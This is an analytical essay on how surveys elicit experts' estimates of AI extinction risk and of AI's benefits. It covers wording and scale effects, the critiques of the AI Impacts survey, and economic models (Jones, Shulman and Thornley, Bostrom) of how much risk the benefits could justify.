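The result for loss of control resembles a well-known finding in psychology. An event with a specified cause is logically less probable than the event alone, but it can seem more probable. Kahneman and Tversky asked forecasting experts how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The average answer was 0.14%. Another group, asked about a Soviet invasion of Poland together with such a suspension, gave 0.47%.

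The invasion probably helped because it gave people a story to imagine. *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* reports a related effect in two experiments, in which mock jurors took a defendant's claim that a DNA match was a coincidence more seriously when they could easily imagine other people who would match. Machines escaping human control is also a familiar story, whereas the phrase "future AI advances" leaves readers to come up with their own.

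Extra detail can also lower an estimate. In a more recent series of experiments, people thought an outcome less likely after learning the small probability of each route to it. A survey that listed ten routes to extinction and the probability of each might therefore get lower answers than the 2023 survey did.

Simply asking about a rare event may affect the answer. Morris (2023) writes in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that people treat tiny probabilities as zero in most situations but overestimate them when asked to think about them. If that applies to experts, even a neutral question about extinction could inflate their estimates.

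The answer scale also affects people's answers. People asked for a percentage may think of the whole numbers from 0 to 100, so 1% feels like the smallest answer available above zero. Unsure respondents also fall back on a few familiar figures. In a nationally representative Dutch survey about health risks, people answered 0%, 50% or 100% less often when they marked a line than when they typed a number. But a line from 0% to 100% isn't much help with rare events, because one in 10,000 and one in a million are practically the same point on it.

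Survey results can also differ because different people answered. Kestin and Soares got a median about ten times as high from their self-selected Harvard audience as AI researchers had given in 2023, but they had also changed the question. They added an assumption about AI companies and offered seven ranges to choose from. The lowest was "under 5%", so an attendee who thought the risk was one in a million had to pick the same range as one who thought it was 4%. Five of the seven ranges were above 20%, and someone without a firm view may have picked one near the middle. With so many differences at once, we can learn very little from the tenfold gap about whether opinion changed between 2023 and 2026.

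### Does the survey exaggerate the danger?

Some AI researchers think the wording of the 2023 survey favoured alarming answers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions started from the perspective of people who fear extinction. Some required respondents to assume that machines will outperform people at everything, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion.

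Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the AI Impacts survey and later regretted it because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected that the organisers had left out the main AI ethics conferences. Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts has received money from funders linked to effective altruism.

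The survey's results count against part of this criticism. None of the three extinction questions contained the assumption that Dietterich objected to, and the question that did contain it had the lowest mean. Van Erven is right that an estimate is hard to assess if nobody has said how the event would happen. But specifying a mechanism might have produced higher estimates, as the loss-of-control question seems to have done.

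AI Impacts mainly addresses the suspicion that worried people were more likely to take part. The invitation gave the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who answered anything reached the end, so few can have quit in protest at the extinction questions. Researchers who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%. The organisers paid respondents $50 each to reduce bias in who replied, and they say it would be strange to spend so much on this and then tilt the survey to please a donor.

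This answers the concern about participation well, but Dietterich also doubted that many respondents had done a careful risk analysis. AI Impacts agrees that the forecasts are unreliable. It argues that policymakers have to rely on guesses about the future anyway, and that the guesses of thousands of fairly well-informed people are often better than a decision-maker's own unstated ones.

AI Impacts also considers whether researchers who say 5% really mean something like 0.0001%. It thinks this is unlikely, because those researchers would have entered 0% or 1% instead. The XPT's public survey weakens this argument, since college graduates gave a median of 5% in one question format and 1 in 15 million in the other.

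Its other argument is stronger. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave estimates similar to or somewhat higher than everyone else's, though some of them may have thought about it a lot because they were already worried.

Headlines about the survey often reported a 5% chance that AI wipes out humanity, but the question also covered permanent and severe disempowerment, which people could survive. AI Impacts acknowledges that it can't tell how much of the 5% is for literal extinction, and that the share may be low.

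### Better ways to ask

Comparisons with known risks may help people who have no feel for small probabilities. Karger tried this during the interview by asking Luisa Rodriguez, the host, how likely an American is to die from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez first guessed less than one in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning is about 1 in 300,000, Rodriguez changed the guess to 1 in 70,000, close to Karger's answer of roughly 1 in 50,000. A single guess is weak evidence, but the comparison raised the estimate here, so comparisons don't always lower estimates.

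The Forecasting Research Institute announced research on this problem in 2023. Morris describes plans to test whether top forecasters contradict themselves when judging very small probabilities, and how accurate they are in simulated worlds where the researchers know the true answer. The institute was also testing new ways of asking questions, and suggested a simpler task in which people would say only whether a risk is higher or lower than a known risk, such as being struck by lightning.

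By September 2024, an experiment led by the researcher Pavel Atanasov had collected forecasts from a few hundred people. Karger said that some ways of asking were producing more accurate answers than others, but didn't know whether this would still be true with more data.

Success on such questions may not carry over to AI. Researchers can look up how many people lightning killed last year, but they have no comparable record for extinction. Karger suggests working up to the harder cases, for example by asking how likely lightning is to kill a random person 50 years from now. Past data would still be relevant, but forecasters would also have to allow for changes in technology.

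A reader of the institute's plans proposed two cheaper remedies. Forecasters could first choose a broad range, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it. Organisers could also point out what a person's answers imply. For instance, someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1% from all biological causes and 0.8% from natural pandemics is attributing 80% of the biological risk to natural pandemics, and may want to reconsider.

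Asking a question in several formats shows how much the wording matters, but a funder still won't know which answer to use. Averaging works tolerably well for waits of 17 and 34 years. It is close to useless for probabilities of 2% and 1 in 30 million, because the result depends so heavily on the type of average. The ordinary average is about 1%, while the geometric mean (the square root of their product) is about 1 in 39,000. Showing experts their own conflicting answers and asking which one they stand by, and why, would be more informative.

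## How experts judge the benefits and set them beside the risks

A few weeks after forecasting catastrophes, LEAP's experts considered AI's possible benefits in the panel's tenth survey, which ran from June 16 to July 7, 2026. The survey again used slow and rapid scenarios for AI progress. The median expert expects much larger benefits if progress is rapid, but the panel also saw a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 in that scenario.

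### Forecasts of the benefits

Some of the largest expected gains are in health. Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria killed about 2.5 million people in 2023, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. For 2050, the median expert forecast 1.65 million deaths from these diseases if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid, a difference of more than 1.1 million deaths a year. Many forecasters doubted that treatments discovered by AI would matter much in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep the death toll high. Several thought AI could still help by reducing poverty.

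US life expectancy rose by about 13 years between 1946 and 2023 and is now about 79. The median expert expects it to reach 85 by 2100 if progress is slow and 95 if progress is rapid. Many forecasters thought richer Americans would get more of the extra years.

Advanced economies have grown by about 2% a year for two decades, and the median expert expects 5% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid. At 5%, an economy doubles in 14 years instead of the 35 it takes at 2%. For emerging and developing economies, the forecast is close to 6%, compared with 4.4% in 2025. Some forecasters argued that AI and robots could bring manufacturing back to rich countries, and that poorer countries could then no longer use it to move workers into more productive jobs.

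Experts are very uncertain about these growth forecasts. The median expert also gave a one-in-ten chance that advanced economies will be growing by at least 10% a year in 2050. In LEAP's first rounds, Murphy and colleagues found that experts' uncertainty about their own forecasts contributed about as much to the total variation in forecasts as their disagreements with one another.

The experts don't expect longer lives and higher incomes to make people much more satisfied. Gallup asks people around the world to rate their lives from 0 to 10, and the average in 2025 was 5.44. Most of the median forecasts for 2040 are about 5.5 to 5.6, whether AI progress is slow or rapid. Forecasters pointed out that the average had hardly moved during the 2008 financial crisis or the COVID-19 pandemic. Some also feared that few people would share in the new wealth, or that AI would take away people's sense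 of purpose.

An expert who cares only about that average sees almost no benefit to weigh against a higher risk of catastrophe. But the average leaves out how long people live. Two people can both rate their lives at 5.5 even if one dies at 85 and the other at 95. So two experts who agree on every forecast can still disagree about the size of the benefit, because one counts satisfaction and the other counts years of life.

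The benefit forecasts also mostly describe outcomes without a catastrophe. A 10% chance of disaster hardly affects a median forecast of life expectancy, since the median falls among the other 90% of outcomes. LEAP did not ask the experts to weigh these benefits against the risk of catastrophe.

### Asking researchers to do the weighing

Some surveys directly measure whether researchers think the benefits are worth the risks. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues analysed answers that their team at University College London collected from 4,260 AI researchers in June and July 2024. Of these researchers, 87% thought AI's benefits equal or outweigh its risks, and 9% thought the risks are greater. When Britain's Office for National Statistics surveyed the public in 2023, the figures were 57% and 28%.

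The 87% includes people who think the benefits and risks are about equal, so it overstates how many researchers expect AI to do more good than harm. The question also doesn't specify how to weigh a small chance of an enormous loss. A researcher who expects AI to go well but sees a 5% chance of extinction could answer either way, depending on whether they focus more on how likely each outcome is or on how bad extinction would be.

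There may also be some self-selection. The team invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers, offered no payment and had a response rate of 7.6%. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that people who choose to answer such questions are unlikely to be perfectly representative.

The finding that seems most relevant to catastrophe came from an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 written answers into about 50 categories, with up to three categories per answer. Malicious use came up in 10.6% of answers, other misuse in 9.9%, misinformation in 8.8% and the impact on jobs in 7.1%. Existential risk came up in 3.4%.

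This result is compatible with the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, in which the median researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The 3.4% is a share of answers, not a probability. If every respondent believed that AI had a 5% chance of causing extinction, but worried more about misinformation because it is already happening, none of them would name extinction.

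A "one thing" question records only each person's top worry. Someone typing a quick reply will probably give whatever comes to mind first, which is often something recent or familiar, and might choose differently after an hour's thought.

The 3.4% also depends on how the team drew its categories. It counted "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately from existential risk. The three add up to 8.4%, close to the figure for misinformation, though the combined share would be lower if some answers fell into more than one category. Some answers about malicious use may also have concerned catastrophes, such as an attack with an AI-designed weapon. Karanam, the survey's main coder, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure is incomplete because a larger group worried about controlling or aligning advanced AI.

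O'Donovan and colleagues did not ask for probabilities. They argue that such questions treat researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hide their uncertainty and the differences between them. Asking about extinction also means deciding in advance which risk matters, while an open question lets people raise concerns the organisers hadn't considered. Karanam adds that the answers are valuable because these researchers influence the direction of AI, whether or not they can predict it.

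This is a good reason to ask the question, and the large effects of wording on extinction estimates give O'Donovan and colleagues further grounds for distrusting probabilities. It is a weaker reason to follow their recommendation, which is to work on risks that already concern the public rather than speculate about future ones. If researchers have no special ability to foresee a catastrophe, the fact that few of them name it as their main worry is poor evidence that it won't happen.

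The low figure makes the 5% harder to interpret, though. A 5% chance of extinction would mean an expected 400 million deaths among people alive today, and it seems odd to believe this and worry more about misinformation. Perhaps many researchers who write "5%" don't believe it firmly enough for it to affect their worries, or perhaps people's worries don't grow in proportion to expected deaths. The surveys had different samples, so comparing them can't settle this.

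Researchers also put familiar harms first when they could choose several answers. In a survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, 75% of those who answered the questions on ethics and safety counted misinformation among the most pressing ethical challenges, and 59% counted privacy (AAAI, 2025). The London result therefore probably reflects what AI researchers think about, which can affect priorities because people tend to work on problems they think about. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked how governments should change their funding for AI, respondents supported healthcare and education much more strongly than military uses.

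Researchers' expectations about what AI will become seem to affect both their hopes and their fears. In the London survey, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable and 24% disagreed. About 5% of those who agreed named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Those who agreed were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. The people with this worry and the people who want fast development could be different members of the same group, but some researchers may expect powerful AI to bring both great benefits and great danger.

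### High risks and high benefits together

*Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (Bao, 2022) asked about risks and benefits separately. A question about the overall balance can't distinguish a researcher who expects little good and little harm from one who expects a great deal of both, since each might say the two are balanced. The 2,352 respondents were US-based scientists who had published research related to AI. They answered in March and April 2022, before the release of ChatGPT.

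The scientists rated the likelihood of ten possible consequences of AI from 1 to 7. Bao then used latent class analysis, a statistical method, to group scientists who gave similar patterns of answers on eight of them. Four of the eight consequences were benefits: a stronger economy, greater national security, better health and help in fighting terrorism. The other four were harms: worse inequality, too much power for some people, threats to personal liberty and lost jobs.

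The largest group of scientists rated both the benefits and the harms as likely. O'Donovan and colleagues recount that this group made up 40.9% of scientists in a 2025 journal article by Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard, compared with 21.2% of the public. The article classed 20.6% of scientists as positive and 9.5% as sceptical. Bao's earlier dissertation had classed 21% as sceptical, so the size of that group seems to depend on the details of the analysis. In both the article and the dissertation, about 41% saw high risks and high benefits.

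In Bao's data, scientists' ratings of the benefits were almost no help in predicting their ratings of the risks, accounting for less than 1% of the variation.

Scientists who expected both agreed about as much as the positive group that regulation may significantly slow important scientific progress (averages of 3.32 and 3.35 on a five-point scale), but they were less inclined to think existing rules for AI applications are sufficient (2.19 against 2.60). They seem to accept that stronger rules may slow progress and to want them anyway.

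None of the harms Bao asked about was a catastrophe. The scientists also rated only how likely each consequence was, not how good or bad it would be. A scientist in the "high risk" group might therefore expect AI to take many jobs but think human extinction impossible.

The survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked about priorities more directly. In it, 77% of respondents prioritized designing AI systems with an acceptable risk-benefit profile over directly pursuing artificial general intelligence, and 23% prioritized pursuing it. According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 67% of the 475 respondents were academics and 19% were from companies. The survey informed a report that 24 experienced researchers worked on between summer 2024 and spring 2025, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025).

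The 77% is hard to interpret because the question leaves "acceptable" undefined. Someone who would tolerate a 5% chance of catastrophe and someone who would tolerate one in a million could both choose that answer. Some respondents may have rejected the direct pursuit of general intelligence because they expected it to fail, since 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to achieve it. The 77% may also come from far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Only 31%, for example, answered those on AI in robots and other physical systems.

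Expecting large benefits doesn't necessarily make people less willing to control AI. *What governs attitudes towards AI* reports surveys of 3,524 US adults and 425 technology workers taking an online master's degree in computer science. It found that perceived benefit influenced people's attitudes to using AI but not to governing it. This fits Bao's largest group, which had high hopes for AI and doubts about existing rules.

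### The affect heuristic

People often judge a technology by how they feel about it, a mental shortcut psychologists call the affect heuristic. Those who like it tend to rate its benefits high and its risks low, while those who dislike it tend to do the reverse. But actual risks and benefits often rise together. A drug strong enough to stop a disease may have severe side effects, and LEAP's experts expect rapid AI progress to save more lives and create more danger.

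An expert's high rating of AI's benefits and low rating of its risks may both come from the same liking for AI. If so, a funder who treats the two ratings as separate reasons to go ahead when setting priorities counts that feeling twice.

The psychologists Ali Siddiq Alhakami and Paul Slovic studied the inverse relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit in 1994. In 2000, Finucane and colleagues ran an experiment on the affect heuristic, which Efendić and colleagues repeated and extended in 2021. Experiments are important here because a correlation alone doesn't prove that feelings are responsible, since some technologies really are both useful and safe.

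*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public Challenge* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) compared how 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany, and 1,100 members of the German public judge AI. Each person was given 15 statements, drawn at random from 71, about what AI might do within ten years. The statements ranged from carrying out medical diagnoses to destroying humanity. For each one, respondents rated the risk to themselves, the benefit, and how positive or negative it would be overall. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100.

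In both groups, people who gave higher risk ratings tended to give lower benefit ratings. The correlation was −0.64 among the public and −0.30 among the experts, where −1 would mean that the two ratings always moved in opposite directions. Experts therefore seem to judge risk and benefit more independently. But when Brauner and colleagues compared the 71 statements with one another, using each group's average ratings, the correlations were almost identical, at −0.52 for the public and −0.53 for the experts.

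Feelings may not explain all of this. Criminal misuse of AI is dangerous and useless to nearly everyone, so a list that includes statements about it will tend to produce a negative correlation between risk and benefit even if everyone judges them accurately. Brauner and colleagues also warn that their choice of topics could have created misleading correlations.

They then estimated how strongly a person's average risk and benefit ratings predict that person's overall rating:

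- Experts: overall value = −10.1 + 0.623 × benefit − 0.195 × risk
- Public: overall value = −3.6 + 0.703 × benefit − 0.361 × risk

The experts weighed benefit about three times as heavily as risk, and the public weighed it about twice as heavily. According to these equations, a typical member of the public who rated AI's benefit at 50 would judge AI negative overall once their risk rating passed about 87. A typical expert who gave the same benefit rating would still judge it very slightly positive at the maximum risk rating of 100.

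The larger weight on benefits may look like the opposite of loss aversion, but ten points of risk are not a loss equal in size to the gain from ten points of benefit. The equations therefore can't show how people would treat a gain and a loss of the same size. The risk question also asked about danger to the respondent personally, while the overall rating could take in everyone. (The researchers had asked about danger to society too, but left it out because the answers closely followed those on personal risk.)

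Comparing the experts' weights with the public's avoids some of these problems because both groups used the same scales, but the result still depends on the method. When Brauner and colleagues repeated the analysis across statements, experts and the public gave risk nearly the same weight (0.48 and 0.50), while experts gave benefit somewhat more weight than the public did (0.80 against 0.71). In both analyses, experts gave benefits more weight relative to risks than the public did, but only the analysis across people suggests that experts care less about risk itself.

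The ratings are also a poor guide to how experts view extinction. Experts gave "destroys humanity" an average risk rating of 31 and "is misused by criminals" a rating of 78, probably because they thought extinction very unlikely within ten years. But they also rated criminal misuse as worse overall (−92 against −81), although they were told to assume that the development came true. Only about 25 experts rated each statement, so the difference could be chance. Even so, with only six points on the original scale, respondents could not indicate that extinction would be thousands of times worse than a crime.

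Experts may have personal reasons to like AI. In surveys from 2024, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues found that 76% of AI experts expected the technology to benefit them personally and 15% expected it to harm them. Among US adults, the figures were 24% and 43%. If experts like AI because they expect to gain from it, the affect heuristic would lower their estimates of its risks. It could also lead safety researchers, who study AI's dangers every day, to underrate its benefits. Brauner and colleagues did not investigate the motives behind people's ratings, so they can't show how large either effect is.

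The form of the question may help explain why Bao found almost no link between scientists' risk and benefit ratings while Brauner and colleagues found a moderate one. Bao asked how likely particular consequences were, which probably leaves less room for a general feeling to influence the answer than asking how risky or useful something is. If so, LEAP's requests for definite quantities, such as deaths and years of life, should also limit that influence. The published medians can't confirm this, because they don't show whether the experts who forecast the longest lives also see the least danger.

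## Calculating whether the benefits justify the risk

LEAP's experts forecast AI's harms and benefits in separate surveys. Weighing them against each other requires a common scale for deaths, years of life and money. Economists and philosophers have built several, and the highest extinction risk worth accepting for advanced AI ranges from close to zero to 97%, depending on what they count.

### A rough comparison of deaths

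A simple comparison, which is not LEAP's own, uses one forecast from each survey. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey on risks, the median chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress, a difference of 8 percentage points. Such a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of about 8.2 billion people, or 820 million. At that minimum, expected deaths are about 66 million higher with rapid progress than with slow progress.

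The median forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey on benefits imply about 1.15 million fewer deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if progress is rapid. Saving 66 million lives at that rate would take about 57 years. If the yearly saving instead grows steadily from zero in 2026 to 1.15 million in 2050 and then stays there, it adds up to about 71 million lives by 2100, which makes the benefit nearly equal to the risk.

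Both sides of the comparison are incomplete. The figure of 66 million expected deaths is a minimum, because a catastrophe could kill far more than a tenth of humanity. If it killed everyone, the expected deaths would be 656 million, and the benefits would take 570 years to match them.

The three diseases are also only a small part of the possible benefits. If each person killed in a catastrophe loses 40 years of life, the 66 million expected deaths amount to about 2.6 billion lost years. The median expert expects US life expectancy in 2100 to be ten years longer with rapid progress than with slow progress. Ten extra years for 330 million Americans would come to 3.3 billion years, enough for the benefits to outweigh the risk even without counting anyone else. However, most of the people who would gain are not yet born.

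The 8-point difference between the medians may not be the increase a typical expert expects. Suppose three experts put the risk at 1%, 2% and 9% with slow progress and, in the same order, at 10%, 3% and 10% with rapid progress. The medians, 2% and 10%, are 8 points apart, but the experts' individual increases are 9, 1 and 1 points, so the median increase is only 1 point. The forecasts are also conditional on the speed of progress and don't show how much risk the speed itself causes. Both problems also apply to the forecasts of disease deaths.

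### Putting a price on a small risk

Governments have to compare lives with money whenever they decide whether a safer road is worth its cost. Many use the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay for a small reduction in their own risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $11.8 million to prevent one expected death.

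Shulman and Thornley report in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the US Department of Transportation's main figure for the value of a statistical life in 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. Researchers estimate such figures by asking people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death, or by looking at what they pay for smoke alarms and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. Because the evidence comes from small risks, it is a poor guide to what someone would want in return for accepting a large one.

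Cost-benefit analysis also discounts the future, giving a benefit less weight the later it comes. The usual reasons are that money spent now could have earned a return elsewhere and that people prefer good things sooner. US agencies use rates between 2% and 7% a year. At 3%, a life saved in 2100 counts for about 1/9 as much as one saved in 2026, and at 7% about 1/150 as much.

Putting a price on risk lets us include benefits other than health. The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's experts how much US chatbot users would have to be paid, on average, to give up AI for a month. The median forecast was about $450 for 2026. For 2030, it was $1,500 if progress is rapid, which is $18,000 a year. An extra 8% chance of an event that kills a tenth of humanity adds 0.8 percentage points to a person's risk of death. At $10 million per life, avoiding that risk is worth $80,000, less than the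 value of five years of AI access at the 2030 rate.

This comparison overstates the case for rapid progress. It again assumes the smallest death toll that counts as a catastrophe, and users would get part of the $18,000 even with slow progress. A minority of heavy users also raises the average. But the comparison shows that the conclusion can easily change once we count everyday usefulness as well as lives saved.

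### What prevention is worth

Shulman and Thornley use the value of a statistical life to work out how much the US government should spend on preventing global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least 5 billion people. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next 100 years: a 10% risk from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from nuclear war. Together these come to about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade if the risk is constant.

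They propose a ten-year programme that includes vaccine development, monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear agreements and AI safety research, at a cost of less than $400 billion. A global catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, so if the programme lowers the risk of one during the decade by 0.1 percentage points, each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million Americans, that would save an expected 181,500 lives, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each. Discounted for ten years at 7%, the benefit is $646 billion, well above the cost.

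These assumptions are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic. With that figure, the $11.8 million value of life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so the argument doesn't depend on longtermism, the view that we should be especially concerned with humanity's long-term future. Shulman and Thornley consider this an advantage because, if governments gave overwhelming weight to the loss of all future generations, they would have to impose extreme sacrifices on people today for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would not accept.

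The weak point is the assumed reduction in risk, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. On the cautious assumptions, the programme is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by at least about 0.06 percentage points. The total is also a poor guide to AI in particular, since AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of it. That part would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by about 1 in 65,000, but nobody knows how much $10 billion would lower the risk.

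A blog post, *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?*, applies the same method to the 2022 tournament. The superforecasters gave a 0.73% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050. A 1% relative reduction in that risk would save about 2,700 expected American lives. At $7 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the reduction would be worth $8.4 billion to the US government. The same relative reduction in nuclear risk would be worth $21 billion.

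If we use the domain experts' 5% instead, the value for AI rises to about $57 billion, which is higher than the value for nuclear risk. The dollar figures are lower bounds, because they assume that a catastrophe kills exactly 10% of people. For 2100, the post values a 1% cut in AI extinction risk at $10.5 billion and a 1% cut in AI catastrophe risk at only $5.9 billion, although every extinction is also a catastrophe.

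A high value doesn't guarantee that a project deserves funding. One reader of the post pointed out that some charities can save a life for about $5,000, so a donor with that option should expect much more from each dollar than a government that pays $7 million per life saved. If the donor counts everyone in the world equally, a 1% cut in AI catastrophe risk by 2050 is worth $217 billion at $7 million per life, but only about $155 million at $5,000 per life.

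In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) reaches a much larger budget. He starts from a value of $10 million per life, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the US economy produces per person in a year. He compares this with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of a year's output facing a death rate of about 0.3%.

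In Jones's main example, the extinction risk is 1% over ten years, and spending could remove at most half of it. Spending equal to one year's entire output would remove a quarter of the total risk. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade, even if future generations are given no weight. If the starting risk is 0.5%, the best share falls to 8.3%. If the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it, the best amount can be zero. The effectiveness of spending is again an assumption, so the model is more useful for showing that the stakes could justify a large budget than for deciding its size.

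### How much risk growth can justify

Spending on prevention is worth considering whatever one thinks of AI's benefits. Whether to accept the risk in the first place depends on how much people gain from becoming richer. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% yearly chance of extinction. (Jones made up the 1% as an illustration.)

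The model measures a person's well-being, or utility, by how much they consume:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1

Here c is consumption, with today's US average set to 1. Being dead has a utility of zero, and the constant ū makes life better than death. The parameter γ (gamma) determines how quickly extra consumption loses value. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

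Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times average annual consumption. A 1% chance of extinction is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption, while a year of AI-driven growth adds 10%, so running the AI is worth the risk for now. But as people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption, and the risk is no longer worth taking once a year of life is worth ten times consumption.

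How soon that happens depends on γ. With γ = 1, consumption has to grow 55-fold, which takes 40 years and brings a total extinction risk of 33%. With γ = 2, people should stop after 4.5 years, when consumption has grown by 57% and the total risk is 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, people should not start at all, because the risk's cost is 12% of consumption, more than the 10% gain.

The sharp change occurs because utility has a ceiling when γ is above 1. With γ = 2, utility equals 7 − 1/c, so it is 6 today and can never exceed 7. Even unlimited wealth would make life only a sixth better, so it is worth risking extinction only if the chance of extinction is below one in seven, or about 14%. If the economy would have grown by 2% a year anyway, the highest acceptable risk falls to about 7%.

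Jones also considers a single decision to adopt AI or not, with all the extinction risk coming at once. This table gives the highest risk worth taking:

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

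Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. This matters far more than unlimited wealth when γ is 2 or 3, because extra years don't lose value the way extra consumption does. In the model, future welfare loses 2% of its weight each year, 1% from discounting and 1% from deaths. Halving the death rate cuts that loss to 1.5%, which makes the whole future a third more valuable. A 25% chance of losing that future would exactly cancel the gain. Faster growth accounts for the rest of the acceptable risk.

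Giving more weight to the distant future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as discounting disappears, because more of the future is at stake. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90% in one of Jones's examples, because every later generation would live longer too. In a simpler case without discounting, where the same number of people are born each year, doubling the length of life justifies a 50% risk. By the same reasoning, the increase in life expectancy from 85 to 95 years that LEAP forecasts for the United States would justify a risk of about 10.5% if everyone in the world gained as much.

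These percentages depend on Jones's assumption that a 10% chance of extinction is as bad as the certain death of 10% of people, since each person has a 10% chance of dying either way. Many people think extinction is worse, and Jones notes that this would justify more caution.

The choice of γ is also open to dispute. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use values from 0.7 to 2, which covers most empirical estimates. But they caution that in this kind of model, γ determines both how people spread consumption over time and how much extinction risk humanity will accept. Someone's savings may reveal very little about their attitude to extinction.

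Growth that would happen without AI also affects the calculation. In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, Houlden (2024) adds 2% yearly growth without AI to Jones's first model. In one case, this shortens the best period of AI use from 37 years to 15. In another, it makes any use of AI a mistake.

### Bostrom's case for accepting high risks

The philosopher Nick Bostrom treats longer lives as the main benefit in this calculation. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, to having risky surgery for a fatal condition. He argues that not building it is dangerous too, because about 170,000 people die every day.

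Suppose the average person has 40 years left to live without superintelligence. If superintelligence succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, and life expectancy rises to about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that superintelligence immediately kills everyone. Launching it increases average life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 exceeds 40, which is true for any x below about 97%. If success adds only 20 years, x must be below about 33%.

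The 170,000 daily deaths are about 62 million a year, close to the 66 million expected deaths in the LEAP comparison. If superintelligence could prevent nearly all of these deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to almost as many deaths as the extra catastrophe risk. But LEAP's experts expect much less from rapid progress, so Bostrom's conclusion depends heavily on a medical breakthrough that they do not forecast.

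The 97% limit also depends on valuing years in the distant future as highly as the next few. With a 3% discount rate, it falls to about 44%. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubles their remaining life or kills them immediately, which suggests that they value later years less.

Launching later is usually also an option, and safety research may lower the risk in the meantime. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calculates the best delay for different starting risks. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months without discounting, or 2.6 years with a 3% discount rate. If it starts at 50%, the delays are 9.4 and 11.3 years. If it starts at 5%, launching immediately is best with or without the discount.

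In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest once researchers have a finished system to study. The best plan is then often to develop the system quickly and pause for months or a few years before using it widely. He also lists ways a pause could backfire, such as driving the work into secret military programmes.

According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), each month of waiting exposes people to the dangers of existing AI systems, but the knowledge gained makes later development safer. A pause lowers the total risk only if that knowledge reduces risk by more than the added exposure increases it. Estimates of the best pause are also fragile. In August 2025, Houlden reported a coding error in the original results and said that corrected code favoured pausing in some cases.

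In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström criticizes Bostrom's calculation for covering only people alive today, although Bostrom's earlier work helped make future generations central to the debate. Häggström also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. That is a guess, but the 97% limit is no better supported as a description of what people want.

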